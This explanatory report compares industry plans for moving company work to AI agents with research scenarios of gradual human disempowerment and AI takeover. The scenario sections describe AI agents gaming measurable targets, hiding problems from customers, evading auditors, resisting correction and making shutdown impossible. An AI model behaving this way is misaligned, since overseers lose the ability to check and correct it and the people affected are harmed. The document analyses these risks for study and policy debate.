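# Company plans for handing work to AI, compared with scenarios of gradual disempowerment and AI takeover

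## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Software companies and management consultancies publish staged plans for moving a firm's work from its employees to AI. These roadmaps usually begin with an AI assistant for every employee and end with AI systems running whole business processes while people set the direction. Researchers who study the large-scale harm AI could do have described firms that go through similar stages with worse outcomes. In some of their scenarios, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated seizure of power. This is usually called gradual disempowerment. Other scenarios end in takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes, by force, by deception or by becoming too entrenched to remove.

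Company plans and AI risk scenarios can describe firms that would be hard to tell apart from the outside. A roadmap that Microsoft published in 2025 ends with a "human-led, agent-operated" company, in which people define strategy and follow the work on dashboards while AI systems carry it out. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines fully automated companies whose "overwhelmed Board members" cannot tell whether their firms serve humanity or merely appease it. Both kinds of firm have directors, owners, customers and rising output. They differ in whether the people at the dashboards could still find out what is going on and change it, whether the figures they watch track what they want, whether owning the firm still gives control over it, and what the AI systems are trying to do.

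### Who writes these texts, and for whom

Microsoft sells the assistants and the agents, as well as Agent 365, which it says is meant to help organisations "see, control, and secure" their agents (Microsoft, 2026). So the company earns money from each step of its roadmap and from the worry that the later steps cause. By Microsoft's own count, reported in Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026), Agent 365 already holds more than 50 million agents. The 2025 roadmap is written for executives, takes its examples from Microsoft's own sales staff and products, and closes by claiming that the real risk is inaction. A chief marketing officer wrote its successor, Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026), which ends with a product announcement.

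Consultancies sell advice on the transition. McKinsey's *The agentic organization* (2025) draws on work with clients and tells leaders that they cannot wait for perfect clarity. The Miami Herald reports that Bain attributes roughly 30 percent of its consulting business to AI and technology and expects 50 percent in the coming years, and that BCG told investors to expect AI work to supply roughly 40 percent of revenue by 2026, twice the 2024 share. Vendors and consultants see more firms attempt the change than most academics do, but their commercial interest is a reason to expect their texts to report successes more often than failures. That interest does not make their plans wrong.

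The risk writers have a different selection problem. Critch addresses researchers and institutions concerned with existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss on that scale. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who write from universities and research organisations, call for new technical and governance research in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). These writers look for ways a handover could fail, and anyone who does that will find some failures that never happen. Researchers who study a danger also have something to gain when it looks large.

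Neither the company plans nor the scenarios are tested forecasts. Microsoft describes the last phase of its 2025 roadmap as "imagining the impossible", and McKinsey estimates that 89 percent of organisations are still in the industrial age. Christiano (2019) concedes in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and Critch presents his scenarios as stories, with variants in which different professions and institutions give way first. None of the four gives dated probabilities that someone could score afterwards.

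### The terms, in an ordinary firm

Take a wholesaler of plumbing parts with two hundred employees. Most of the vocabulary can be pinned to something that happens there.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. In this report, an agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with tools, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. For example, a program that notices that stock of a valve is running low, compares three suppliers and places the order is an agent.

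A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. When a program orders valves for a purchasing manager, its principals are the manager and, behind her, the board and the shareholders. Whoever makes the request may not be the principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and notes that this user may be another AI system. In the last phase of Microsoft's roadmap, agents work mostly with other agents, so the chain from a shareholder to an order can contain several agents in a row with no person between them.

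A person is in the loop when she approves individual actions, and above the loop when she sets goals and reviews results and exceptions. A credit controller is in the loop if she approves each reminder letter before it goes out, and above it if she sets the policy on late payers and reads a weekly list of complaints. Industry usage is looser. In McKinsey's podcast *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn't—yet*, senior partner Alexis Krivkovich illustrates "above the loop" with agents that prepare cases for the American Arbitration Association. The agents assemble the timeline, review the facts, consider both sides and reach a decision, and a human then asks whether he agrees. By the definition above, that person is in the loop, because he judges each case. The distinction matters because the claim that a human will catch mistakes is much stronger for someone who looks at every decision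 than for someone who looks at a summary.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. The wholesaler pays its sales staff by revenue because nobody can measure customers' goodwill. Christiano's examples include profit as a stand-in for value to consumers and reported crimes as a stand-in for crime. Firms cannot do without proxies, but proxies become a problem when someone or something pursues the number in ways that don't serve the original purpose. For example, an agent whose target is a short average time to close complaints may close them unread because that is fastest.

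An AI system A is intent-aligned with a human operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition comes from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls such a system "aligned"; he uses the narrower term "intent alignment" in a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition covers a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If a manager wants steel valves and an agent orders brass because it believes she wants brass, the agent is mistaken but still intent-aligned. It would not be intent-aligned if it chose whichever supplier made its own performance figures look best, knowing that she would object. Christiano describes the definition as extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and what "what H wants" means for a person.

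Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply it to economies and states as well as AI systems. The ordering agent can therefore be aligned in Christiano's sense while the economy it operates in is badly misaligned in theirs.

Nominal oversight means that people hold formal authority but can no longer understand, check or change what happens. The wholesaler's finance director has only nominal oversight if she signs a weekly file of thousands of payments but cannot explain any of them and cannot hold the file back without stopping the firm. Christiano describes leaders who find that their "nominal authority" no longer gives them control over their institutions. On a smaller scale, Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve an agent's actions may drift into "meaningless rubber stamping".

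Being in the loop does not protect against this. A clerk who approves 400 payments an hour has nine seconds for each. A manager above the loop who can open any record and reverse any rule may have much more real control than the clerk.

### A scale of four stages

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation that regulators and the car industry now use. Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only watch the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

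These scales grade a machine or one person's interaction with it. Comparing roadmaps with risk scenarios requires a scale for a whole firm, so this report defines four stages below, which were made for this comparison and are not an industry standard.

Paying suppliers' invoices shows how they differ. At the wholesaler, as in most firms, someone checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, resolves any discrepancy, gets approval and schedules the payment.

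| Stage | What AI does | Paying a supplier's invoice | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Helps employees with their own work | An assistant reads the scanned invoice and drafts an email about a missing delivery note | A clerk compares the documents, decides and pays |
| 2. Delegated tasks | Carries out tasks that a person hands over | An agent matches a batch of invoices to orders and deliveries and proposes payments | The clerk chooses the batch and approves each payment, in the loop |
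| 3. Whole processes | Agents run a process from start to finish | Agents receive, check, dispute and pay invoices, and other agents audit the results | A manager sets spending limits and handles exceptions, above the loop |
| 4. The whole firm | Agents run everything, strategy included | Agents decide which suppliers to keep, when to pay them, and whether to go on trading in these goods at all | Directors and shareholders hold legal authority and receive reports |

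Suppose a fraudster sends a forged invoice for a modest sum. At stage 2 it passes in front of the clerk, who may not be paying attention. At stage 3 nobody sees it unless a rule or an auditing agent flags it. At stage 4 agents also write the rules and decide how much fraud the firm should tolerate.

Microsoft's 2025 roadmap runs from stage 1 only to stage 3, because people still set the strategy. McKinsey's plan, which keeps people mostly above the loop, also aims for stage 3. Critch's "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another, belongs to stage 4.

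Different parts of a firm can be at different stages. Microsoft describes its sales organisation as working in all three of Microsoft's phases at once, and said in 2026 that not every process should move to the most automated pattern. The scale also does not imply that one stage must lead to the next. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, for example by requiring a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to narrow that choice, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind firms that give it up. The accounts disagree about whether a company can stop at stage 2 or 3 and stay in business.

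### Three ways in which two accounts can differ

Two writers can describe the same stage but make different predictions about it. They might disagree, for example, about whether the manager above the loop will notice when agents begin to overpay a supplier. Records from real firms could show who is right.

They can also agree on every event but value it differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay wealthy, and perhaps become wealthier, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. They count this as an enormous loss even if the quality of life never falls below today's. A reader who cares chiefly about living standards might call the same future a success, and checking the facts would not settle their disagreement.

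The plans and scenarios can also differ in how much of the world they cover. Microsoft's roadmap follows a single company, whose labour costs fall and whose profit margins rise. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economy, culture and states together, and at that scale the wages one firm saves are income that other firms' customers no longer have. They put consumer spending at around 70 percent of American GDP and labour's share at around 60 percent. The wholesaler can shrink its accounts department and prosper, but if every firm does the same, there may not be enough people able to buy what they sell. Microsoft could therefore be right about one company while Kulveit and colleagues are right about the whole economy. Critch makes a similar point about his own field. He says a catastrophe can be explained both by the actions of particular agents and by competitive pressure, just as the body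 can be described by both chemistry and biology.

In practice, the three kinds of difference occur together. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* appears to deny disempowerment when it claims that as agents take on execution, "our own agency expands". Agency there means an employee's room to direct work, make decisions and own the outcome, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity's ability to command resources and influence events. An accounts manager who once had four clerks and now directs forty agents may well have gained agency in Microsoft's sense. If the clerks have lost their jobs, they are unlikely to appear in the company's survey, which covered 20,000 workers who use AI. This part of the disagreement is about scope. The rest is about whether the manager will actually direct her forty agents or only be nominally in charge of them, which is a matter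 of prediction.

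## The industry case for handing over operations

The case for handing operations to AI is that companies want more done than their employees have hours or energy for, and hiring takes time and money. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) presents agents as capacity that a firm can buy when it needs it, which Microsoft calls "intelligence on tap". Output can then grow faster than the payroll. Employees stop answering routine emails and compiling reports, and spend the time on work that needs judgment or contact with other people. Vendors say that both the company and its staff gain, and that companies that start late may never catch up.

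### Microsoft's phases and patterns

Microsoft divides the change into three phases. First, an AI assistant helps employees do their work better and faster. Then agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on specific tasks at a person's direction, such as drafting a product launch plan. In the last phase, agents run entire processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. Microsoft's example is a supply chain in which agents handle the logistics from end to end while people guide the system, resolve exceptions and manage supplier relationships. In 2025 Microsoft expected every organisation to be on this path within two to five years, but thought the full transformation would take decades.

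Microsoft's *Becoming a Frontier Firm*, a guide for executives, describes how decisions shift to AI in phases. In phase 1, decision-making doesn't change. In phase 2, the firm lets agents make some decisions within set bounds and defines when a person must step in, for instance when the agent's confidence falls below 90 percent or a transaction exceeds $10,000. By phase 3, machines set prices, approve credit, route service requests and schedule maintenance. People keep the strategic, creative and ethical decisions, and a single manager could oversee hundreds of AI "workers" using dashboards. Microsoft summarizes this as "humans articulate intent and constraints, and AI figures out actions".

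The guide also explains how to move a task from one phase to the next. Managers look for tasks in which staff already use AI routinely. If the marketing staff regularly draft social media posts with an assistant, the firm can have an agent produce the posts from a calendar and leave people only the approval. For more consequential work, Microsoft suggests running the agent alongside people for a time. Both make decisions, but only the people's take effect, and the firm compares the two before giving the agent more autonomy. At the plumbing wholesaler, an agent could spend three months deciding which invoices to pay while the clerk went on paying them, so the finance director would know the agent's error rate before she handed anything over.

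This trial period is the most careful part of the plan, but it works best where mistakes show up quickly. The supplier's next statement will probably reveal a wrongly paid invoice, but a bad loan may take years to default, and credit approval is one of the decisions Microsoft would give to machines.

For supervision in phase 3, Microsoft recommends written limits on what an agent may approve, independent audits, checks for bias, and regular reviews by directors of the performance and risks of a company's AI systems. It suggests that some boards may set up their own AI oversight body.

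In 2026 Microsoft described the same change as four patterns of work, each named for the person's role. It drew them from software engineering, where it says teams have moved through all four in a few years. An author produces the work and asks AI for a sentence or a line of code. An editor states what she wants and corrects the AI's draft. A director writes a specification and hands over a whole task for AI to complete in the background. An orchestrator designs a system of agents that work in parallel and bring her only the exceptions. On the four-stage scale, the author is at stage 1, the editor and director are at or near stage 2, and the orchestrator is at stage 3.

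Under the post's approach, leaders choose a pattern for each piece of work, which is more cautious than moving through three phases in order. But the post also says that firms that rebuild themselves this way become "harder to catch with every cycle", and a leader who believes that will soon feel unable to choose the slower patterns.

### McKinsey's agentic organization

McKinsey describes an "agentic organization", a company in which people and AI agents work side by side at almost no additional cost per unit of output. Its main example is a bank of the future. When a customer wants to buy a house, her personal AI concierge starts a series of workflows. One agent suggests properties, another underwrites the mortgage and tailors the offer to her finances, compliance agents check the deal against the bank's policies, a contracting agent finalises the agreements, and another pays out the loan.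 Human supervisors, mortgage experts and frontline employees oversee the process. McKinsey adds that the bank might later offer furnishing, renovation and energy upgrades.

Most companies have added AI to processes built for people, and in *Six shifts to build the agentic organization of the future* McKinsey blames this for gains that rarely show up in profits. It recommends starting from the desired outcome, designing the process for agents, and then bringing people back where they add judgment, empathy or creativity. A loan process redesigned this way still has every step a loan officer would recognise, but she doesn't need to start any of them. McKinsey's "AI-first" design requires a justification for including a person, whereas under Microsoft's trial period it is the agent that has to earn a place in the process.

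The economic attraction is the marginal cost, meaning what it costs to handle one more case. McKinsey sees the potential to bring it down toward the cost of compute, the processing power that the agents use. Some invented figures for the wholesaler show what this requires. Say that a clerk's time costs $3 per invoice and an agent's computing costs 5 cents, and that 5 percent of invoices still need the clerk. Each additional invoice then costs

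5 cents + (5% × $3) = 20 cents,

plus a share of the supervisors' salaries, which hardly change with one more invoice. The firm has saved more than nine-tenths of the original cost. But three-quarters of what remains pays for human attention. Halving the price of computing would save 2.5 cents per invoice, while halving the number of exceptions would save 7.5 cents. A manager with a cost target will therefore look hardest at the cases that still go to a person.

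McKinsey describes the challenge as having enough oversight to manage risk "without pulling agents back to human speed", and expects people's capacity for oversight to limit how far firms can go. In its experience, a team of two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents, or between 10 and 50 per person, running a whole process such as taking on a new customer or closing the books. McKinsey gives no error rates for such teams, so the ratio shows what some clients have set up but not how well it works.

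Other agents would do much of the checking. Critic agents look for faults in what the working agents produce, guardrail agents enforce company policy, and compliance agents watch for changes in regulation. For a payment to a valve supplier, a critic agent might check whether the delivery note matches the order, and a guardrail agent might block the transfer because it exceeds a limit. Compliance officers would write policies, watch for outliers and adjust how closely people are involved, instead of reviewing files line by line.

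Agents are also moving into work that has always belonged to senior managers. McKinsey reports that some early adopters are experimenting with using separate agents to propose budgets, run forecasts and report the results. The finance chief interprets their output, tests it against different scenarios and still makes the decision, but chooses among options that agents have prepared.

### Plans that reach the whole firm

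Microsoft and McKinsey both describe companies that people still direct. Others in the industry have described something closer to stage 4, usually in far less detail.

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking progress toward AI that outperforms people, according to an OpenAI spokesman cited in a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. Level 1 is conversational AI, and level 2 is "reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Level 3 agents can act on a user's behalf for several days, and level 4 systems come up with innovations. Level 5, "organizations", is "AI that can do the work of an organization", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). OpenAI's leaders considered the scale a work in progress.

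The scale measures what AI can do and doesn't specify who directs the work or what role people have. A board could in principle use a level 5 system and still make every important decision itself. Axios noted that neither OpenAI's levels nor a similar set from Google DeepMind referred to systems acting on their own initiative.

Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology executives had a betting pool on the first year in which a one-person company would be worth a billion dollars. Altman said this would have been "unimaginable without AI and now will happen". The investors Confino interviewed agreed. They argued that a software product needs no factories or dealerships, and that once it exists, most of the remaining work is finding users. AI tools for marketing, legal work and programming could do work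 that used to need whole departments.

The dating site Plenty of Fish is a partial precedent. In 2008 its founder was its only employee, and it made $10 million in profit. By the time he sold it for $575 million in 2015, it had about 75 employees. Altman is betting that AI would make those 75 unnecessary. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder, warned that some companies would count as one-person firms only on a technicality, because they used contractors. NYU professor Vasant Dhar doubted that founders would trust AI with a contract on which the whole company depended. Even if Altman is right, the founder presumably still chooses the company's purpose. The one-person firm is therefore at the border between stages 3 and 4, because it has no other employees but its owner is still in charge.

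Among vendors, SAP, whose software many large companies use for accounting and purchasing, has the boldest slogan. At its 2026 conference, its chief executive, Christian Klein, presented the "Autonomous Enterprise", which SAP (2026) describes as a future "where agents run the business and you can focus on what truly matters". The product is narrower than the slogan and fits stage 3. Gilbane's *SAP unveils the Autonomous Enterprise* (2026) lists more than 50 assistants for areas such as finance and procurement, which coordinate over 200 specialised agents to run processes from start to finish. Klein argues that customers can trust SAP with critical processes, where "almost right" is not good enough, because it anchors the agents in a company's existing data and controls. Techzine's *SAP launches the Autonomous Enterprise at Sapphire 2026* (2026) calls it an entirely separate question whether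 customers will let SAP run their processes this way.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) goes further, defining "autonomous business" as a strategy in which self-learning software agents and "machine customers" make decisions, take action and create new kinds of value. Machine customers are software that buys things, so agents would act as both buyers and sellers. In a survey of 469 chief executives and other senior leaders, Gartner found that eight in ten expected autonomous business to be the dominant form by 2030. Tech.co's *27% of CEOs Expect to Operate Without Human Intervention by 2028* takes its headline figure from the same research. These numbers are useful as a record of what executives expect and may plan for. They are less useful as forecasts, because executives have no special knowledge of what agents will be able to do in 2030, and many will have formed their expectations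 by listening to vendors and analysts.

### The evidence the companies offer

Microsoft cites a "capacity gap" as evidence for the shortage of working time. In its 2025 survey of 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 countries, 53 percent of leaders said employees must raise their productivity at least moderately, while 80 percent of all workers agreed that they had struggled during the past year with too little time or energy to do their work.

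Both answers are believable, but they don't show that handing work to AI is the remedy. An overstretched company could also hire, drop some projects or hold fewer meetings. Microsoft's own data suggest that fewer meetings would help. It found that a meeting, email or chat interrupts employees every two minutes of the working day, though this figure covers only the fifth of its users who receive the most. Those people lose some of their capacity to meetings and messages in office software that Microsoft sells.

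Microsoft compares what it calls Frontier Firms with ordinary firms to show that agents help. Of 9,037 leaders in the survey, 844, or about 9 percent, worked at companies that qualified. Of those 844, 71 percent said their company was thriving, compared with 39 percent of workers globally. This compares leaders with workers of every rank, and leaders in the same survey were more positive about AI on every measure of what Microsoft calls an "agent boss" mindset. Comparing the 844 with the remaining leaders would have been fairer. A company also qualifies as a Frontier Firm only if the respondent reports some return on AI already and believes that agents are key to getting more, so Microsoft selected companies that were already satisfied. Microsoft notes that its results are statistically significant, which rules out chance but doesn't correct for this selection.

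The 2026 survey, which left out people who never use AI at work, has a similar problem. In it, 58 percent of respondents said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. Microsoft also concluded that culture, management and other organisational factors account for about twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual mindset and behaviour. Microsoft is more careful in the method section than in the headlines, noting that each respondent reported every variable at the same time and that the relationships are "statistical associations, not causal effects". For example, someone who likes her job may well speak highly of her manager, her company's culture and her AI tools.

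The strongest research cited in the 2025 report comes from outside Microsoft. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, individuals with AI outperformed teams without it, and teams with AI were best at producing the highest-quality work. Such an experiment can show cause and effect, but this one tested people working with AI, so it supports phase 1 and perhaps phase 2. It provides little evidence about a process that agents run while people watch for exceptions.

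Companies making the case for handing operations to AI rely mostly on anecdotes. Microsoft mentions a solo founder on track to earn $2 million in a year from an AI-powered staffing business, a five-person start-up whose margins rose by 20 percent, and the chemicals company Dow, which projected savings of millions from an agent that spots misapplied fees in its supply chain. McKinsey describes a global bank that checks customers' identities with ten squads of agents, and another that cut the time and effort of modernising its old computer systems by up to 50 percent. That figure is a maximum and doesn't show the typical reduction. McKinsey doesn't name either bank, so outsiders cannot ask them what went wrong. Its advice on getting value from agents likewise draws on more than 50 projects that it led itself.

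The anecdotes show that some companies have tried stage 3 on real work and found it worth continuing, but not how often it succeeds. More broadly, McKinsey's *Rethink management and talent for agentic AI* reports that more than 80 percent of companies using generative AI see no material contribution to their profits yet. McKinsey takes this as a reason to redesign whole processes, because adding AI to old ones has achieved little. It could equally mean that the technology was less useful than its buyers had hoped. Results from companies that have redesigned their processes, including those that failed, would help settle the question.

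### Why people would still have work

The companies expect people to remain even if agents can run processes. For its fullest explanation, Microsoft cites three limits on replacing human work from the economist Daniel Susskind's essay *What Will Remain for People to Do?* (2025).

People and AI may work more efficiently together than AI does alone. In Microsoft's example, AI plans delivery routes and human dispatchers deal with a blocked road or a missing driver. This reason for keeping people involved holds as long as the dispatchers add more value than they cost, and it weakens as AI gets better at handling disruptions.

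Customers may also prefer a person even where a machine would do the job equally well. A bank's AI can model the risks of an investment, but a client making a major decision may want to talk to an adviser she trusts. Better AI does not remove this preference, although cheaper services have often changed customers' habits.

The third limit is moral judgment. Lawyers may use AI to summarise past cases, but society expects a person to answer for the outcome of a high-stakes negotiation. This is probably the most durable of Susskind's reasons, since no gain in skill can settle who ought to be responsible. It is also the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a company can always find someone to sign.

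Susskind's limits explain why people might keep their jobs, but not whether they would keep control. The dispatcher, the adviser and the negotiator could all keep working in a company whose direction none of them influences. McKinsey comes closer to addressing control when it insists that people hold "final accountability" and that leaders set the policies agents must follow. It expects a new kind of generalist to supervise agents across several fields, while specialists handle exceptions and safeguard quality.

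The companies are hopeful about the number of jobs, but their customers are divided. Gartner predicts that autonomous business will create more work for people in the long run, and argues that layoffs free up money without producing a return. Microsoft tells executives that they can grow their workforce overall by retraining people whose tasks disappear. But in Microsoft's 2025 survey, 33 percent of leaders were considering using AI to reduce headcount, while 32 percent were considering an increase.

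### What the case takes for granted

McKinsey and Microsoft state some of their assumptions openly. McKinsey says the pace will depend on better models, computing power, regulation and public acceptance, and it is certain that organisations that adapt faster will win early. Microsoft says a company in phase 3 needs society's trust to operate at all. It also warns that people must keep up with the agents they evaluate, because one bad output is manageable but bad outputs at scale compound. Both companies accept that oversight takes effort and money.

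The companies say much less about why the handover should stop at strategy. The reasons for giving pricing to agents are speed, cost and the ability to weigh more data than people can, and these would also apply to strategy if agents became good at it. Microsoft assigns strategic decisions to people but gives no reason that would still hold if AI were the better strategist. It already advises executives in phase 1 to treat its assistant as a "thought partner" in strategic planning. Its test for moving ordinary tasks forward is whether people have got used to AI's help and found it useful, and a board could apply that test to its own work.

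The plans also assume that leaders can express what they want as goals and constraints, and that the results will show whether they succeeded. Microsoft suggests retraining a sales agent on the deals it has won and lost. This would teach it to win deals, including those not worth winning. McKinsey's critic and compliance agents protect the company only if they catch errors that the working agents miss, and agents built on the same underlying model may miss the same errors.

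Another assumption is that people could take the work back. An accounts department that has not matched an invoice in five years may be unable to tell whether AI agents are doing it properly, let alone take over when they fail. McKinsey warns of such "skill atrophy" and recommends continuous training. In Microsoft's 2026 survey, 43 percent of the most advanced AI users said they deliberately do some work without AI to keep their skills sharp. Neither company explains how a firm would keep paying for such practice after its competitors had cut it.

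Finally, both companies assume that an agent pursues the goal it has been given. Microsoft lists data leaks, unintended actions and unauthorised access as ways agents can go wrong, and responds with permissions, monitoring and audit trails, much as a firm would for any employee or piece of software. Those controls are sensible whatever an agent is trying to do, but they would have to be much stronger if some agents were working around them.

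## The case that people lose influence gradually

People could lose control of a firm, or of a whole economy, even if every AI system stays within its permissions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) briefly describes how this could happen, starting with steps that resemble a vendor's roadmap. AI systems write emails and handle administrative work, and companies that save money this way give them more to do. Business soon moves too fast for human managers to follow, and companies replace them with AI because any company that refused would immediately lose money. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible to whoever takes it. By the end, people can't switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods.

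Longer accounts try to explain why nobody would stop halfway. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano blames the pursuit of goals that are easy to measure. Critch blames competition. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people largely because they need people.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano argues that trial and error works better when results are quick and easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning improves a program by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well, so it helps far more with persuasion. Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen that tendency until powerful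 AI systems with simple targets determine where society goes, and people's own reasoning about the future counts for little.

At first, agents that are given targets meet them by doing useful work. A wholesaler's agent that must raise profit, for example, finds cheaper valves and delivers them sooner. As agents get better at finding strategies, they also find ways to meet their targets without helping anyone. Christiano thinks that corporations would eventually make their profits mostly through manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft, and that police systems would lower the number of complaints by suppressing them.

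People would notice some of this and respond by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses, which Christiano expects to work for a while. But as the economy grows more complicated, people can no longer work out what is wrong with a proxy, and they give that job to AI. That AI also needs a target, which will again be something people can measure. Suppose the wholesaler finds that its sales agent misleads plumbers about how long a valve lasts, and buys a second agent to reduce misleading claims. If the second agent is scored on the number of misleading claims that customers report, both agents do better when customers never find out.

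There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People get richer for a while. Many have a vague sense that something is off, and they support reform movements that don't know what to reform. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people disagree in good faith, because what the AI systems do looks much like corporate lobbying, and their long-term aims may seem no worse than those of shareholders. The dashboards in the last phase of Microsoft's plan would be little help, since they would show the same figures that the agents had learned to improve.

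The post explains less about why the loss would be permanent. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five reasons. Companies and governments that refuse such systems fall behind those that accept them. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. The evidence of harm stays ambiguous because the easily measured figures all look good. These three reasons explain a delay. The other two explain why the delay would never end. Society would come to depend on the systems and lose the skills to replace them, and the systems might resist correction because it would lower their scores.

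Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and a tribe that didn't buy guns risked destruction by one that did. So each tribe had good reason to trade, even though the Māori as a whole were losing control of the country. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and they later turned to confiscation and war. The parallel is imperfect because the British had their own aims and were ready to fight for them. It fits an economy with hostile AI systems better than one that merely has bad targets.

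The adoption of farming is a closer precedent for dependence on AI. On one reading of the archaeological evidence, farming made people less healthy for thousands of years. They couldn't go back, even though no outside power stopped them, because hunting and gathering would no longer feed their larger populations and they had lost some of the skills. Clarke considers the precedents far from decisive, and notes that researchers dispute some of the health evidence.

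It is also unclear how bad Christiano's outcome would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow extinction to lives much better than today's, and thinks Christiano meant a world that is better than today's but where human values are only one influence among many. If Clarke is right, a company could contribute to what Christiano calls failure even while making its customers richer every year and meeting every target in its roadmap.

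### Automated firms that trade with each other

Critch's story begins with a "management assistant" that vendors could sell today under another name. The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them and even settle conflicts between employees. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive.

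The most automated companies close deals faster than others and increasingly trade among themselves. They supply each other with materials, buildings and electricity, and some own robots that can make almost anything. In time this production web needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops an AI engineer that improves the management assistant, and within a few years most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. The scenario up to this point could be read as the vendors' own vision of success.

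Outside control weakens at the same time. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies settle their accounts in digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. The courts can do little, because competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Directors cannot tell whose interests their companies serve. Each company roughly aims to maximize production, but its real objective is encoded in a large set of numbers that engineers tuned years earlier to produce good business results. Nobody can work out the objective from those numbers. By the time people agree that these objectives threaten their survival, they rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies, which no longer need anyone's goodwill, gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

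Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the details hardly matter. Version 1a is the one above. In version 1b the first product is a coding assistant, and engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In version 1c the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

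All three versions end in extinction because the same pressure drives them. Critch calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process" and illustrates it with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Competition makes the production web robust. If one firm hesitates to automate its purchasing, a rival takes its customers, and the economy automates purchasing anyway. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company is therefore not enough. Critch thinks it may even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete, just as it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to keep one person away.

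The argument is strongest as advice about where to look for problems, because a regulator who removes one reckless firm from a market that rewards recklessness will probably soon face another. The matching endings are weaker evidence than they seem, because Critch wrote all of them and every version assumes that firms must automate or fail. A reviewer commenting on the same page disputes that assumption, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Critch himself cites work showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. Another reader, who says Christiano holds a similar view, thinks the biggest problems do concern what particular agents are trying to do.

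Even if competition works as Critch describes and companies slip out of their directors' control, competition alone would not lead them to use up the oxygen. For that, the production web must also be able to defend its facilities and have objectives that it can pursue without customers.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to society as a whole. They make six claims, which in outline run as follows:

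1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the systems will serve people less well.
4. AI may also pursue a system's existing goals more ruthlessly than people would, which makes any mismatch worse.
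5. A system that stops serving people can pull others the same way, as rich companies have often influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence step by step, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. That claim rests on a distinction that *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, draws between explicit and implicit ways of keeping institutions aligned with people. Voting and consumer choice are explicit. Implicit alignment arises because institutions cannot function without people's cooperation. A haulier that wants its lorries overloaded must find drivers willing to take them out, and a government that wants to suppress a protest must find soldiers who will obey. Once machines do this work, nobody is in a position to refuse, even if the law has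 not changed.

Labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. The figures overlap because households spend much of what they earn. People receive wages because employers need their work, and their purchases influence what companies produce. If wages fall and nothing replaces them, households can buy less, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to supply other companies, as they do in Critch's production web.

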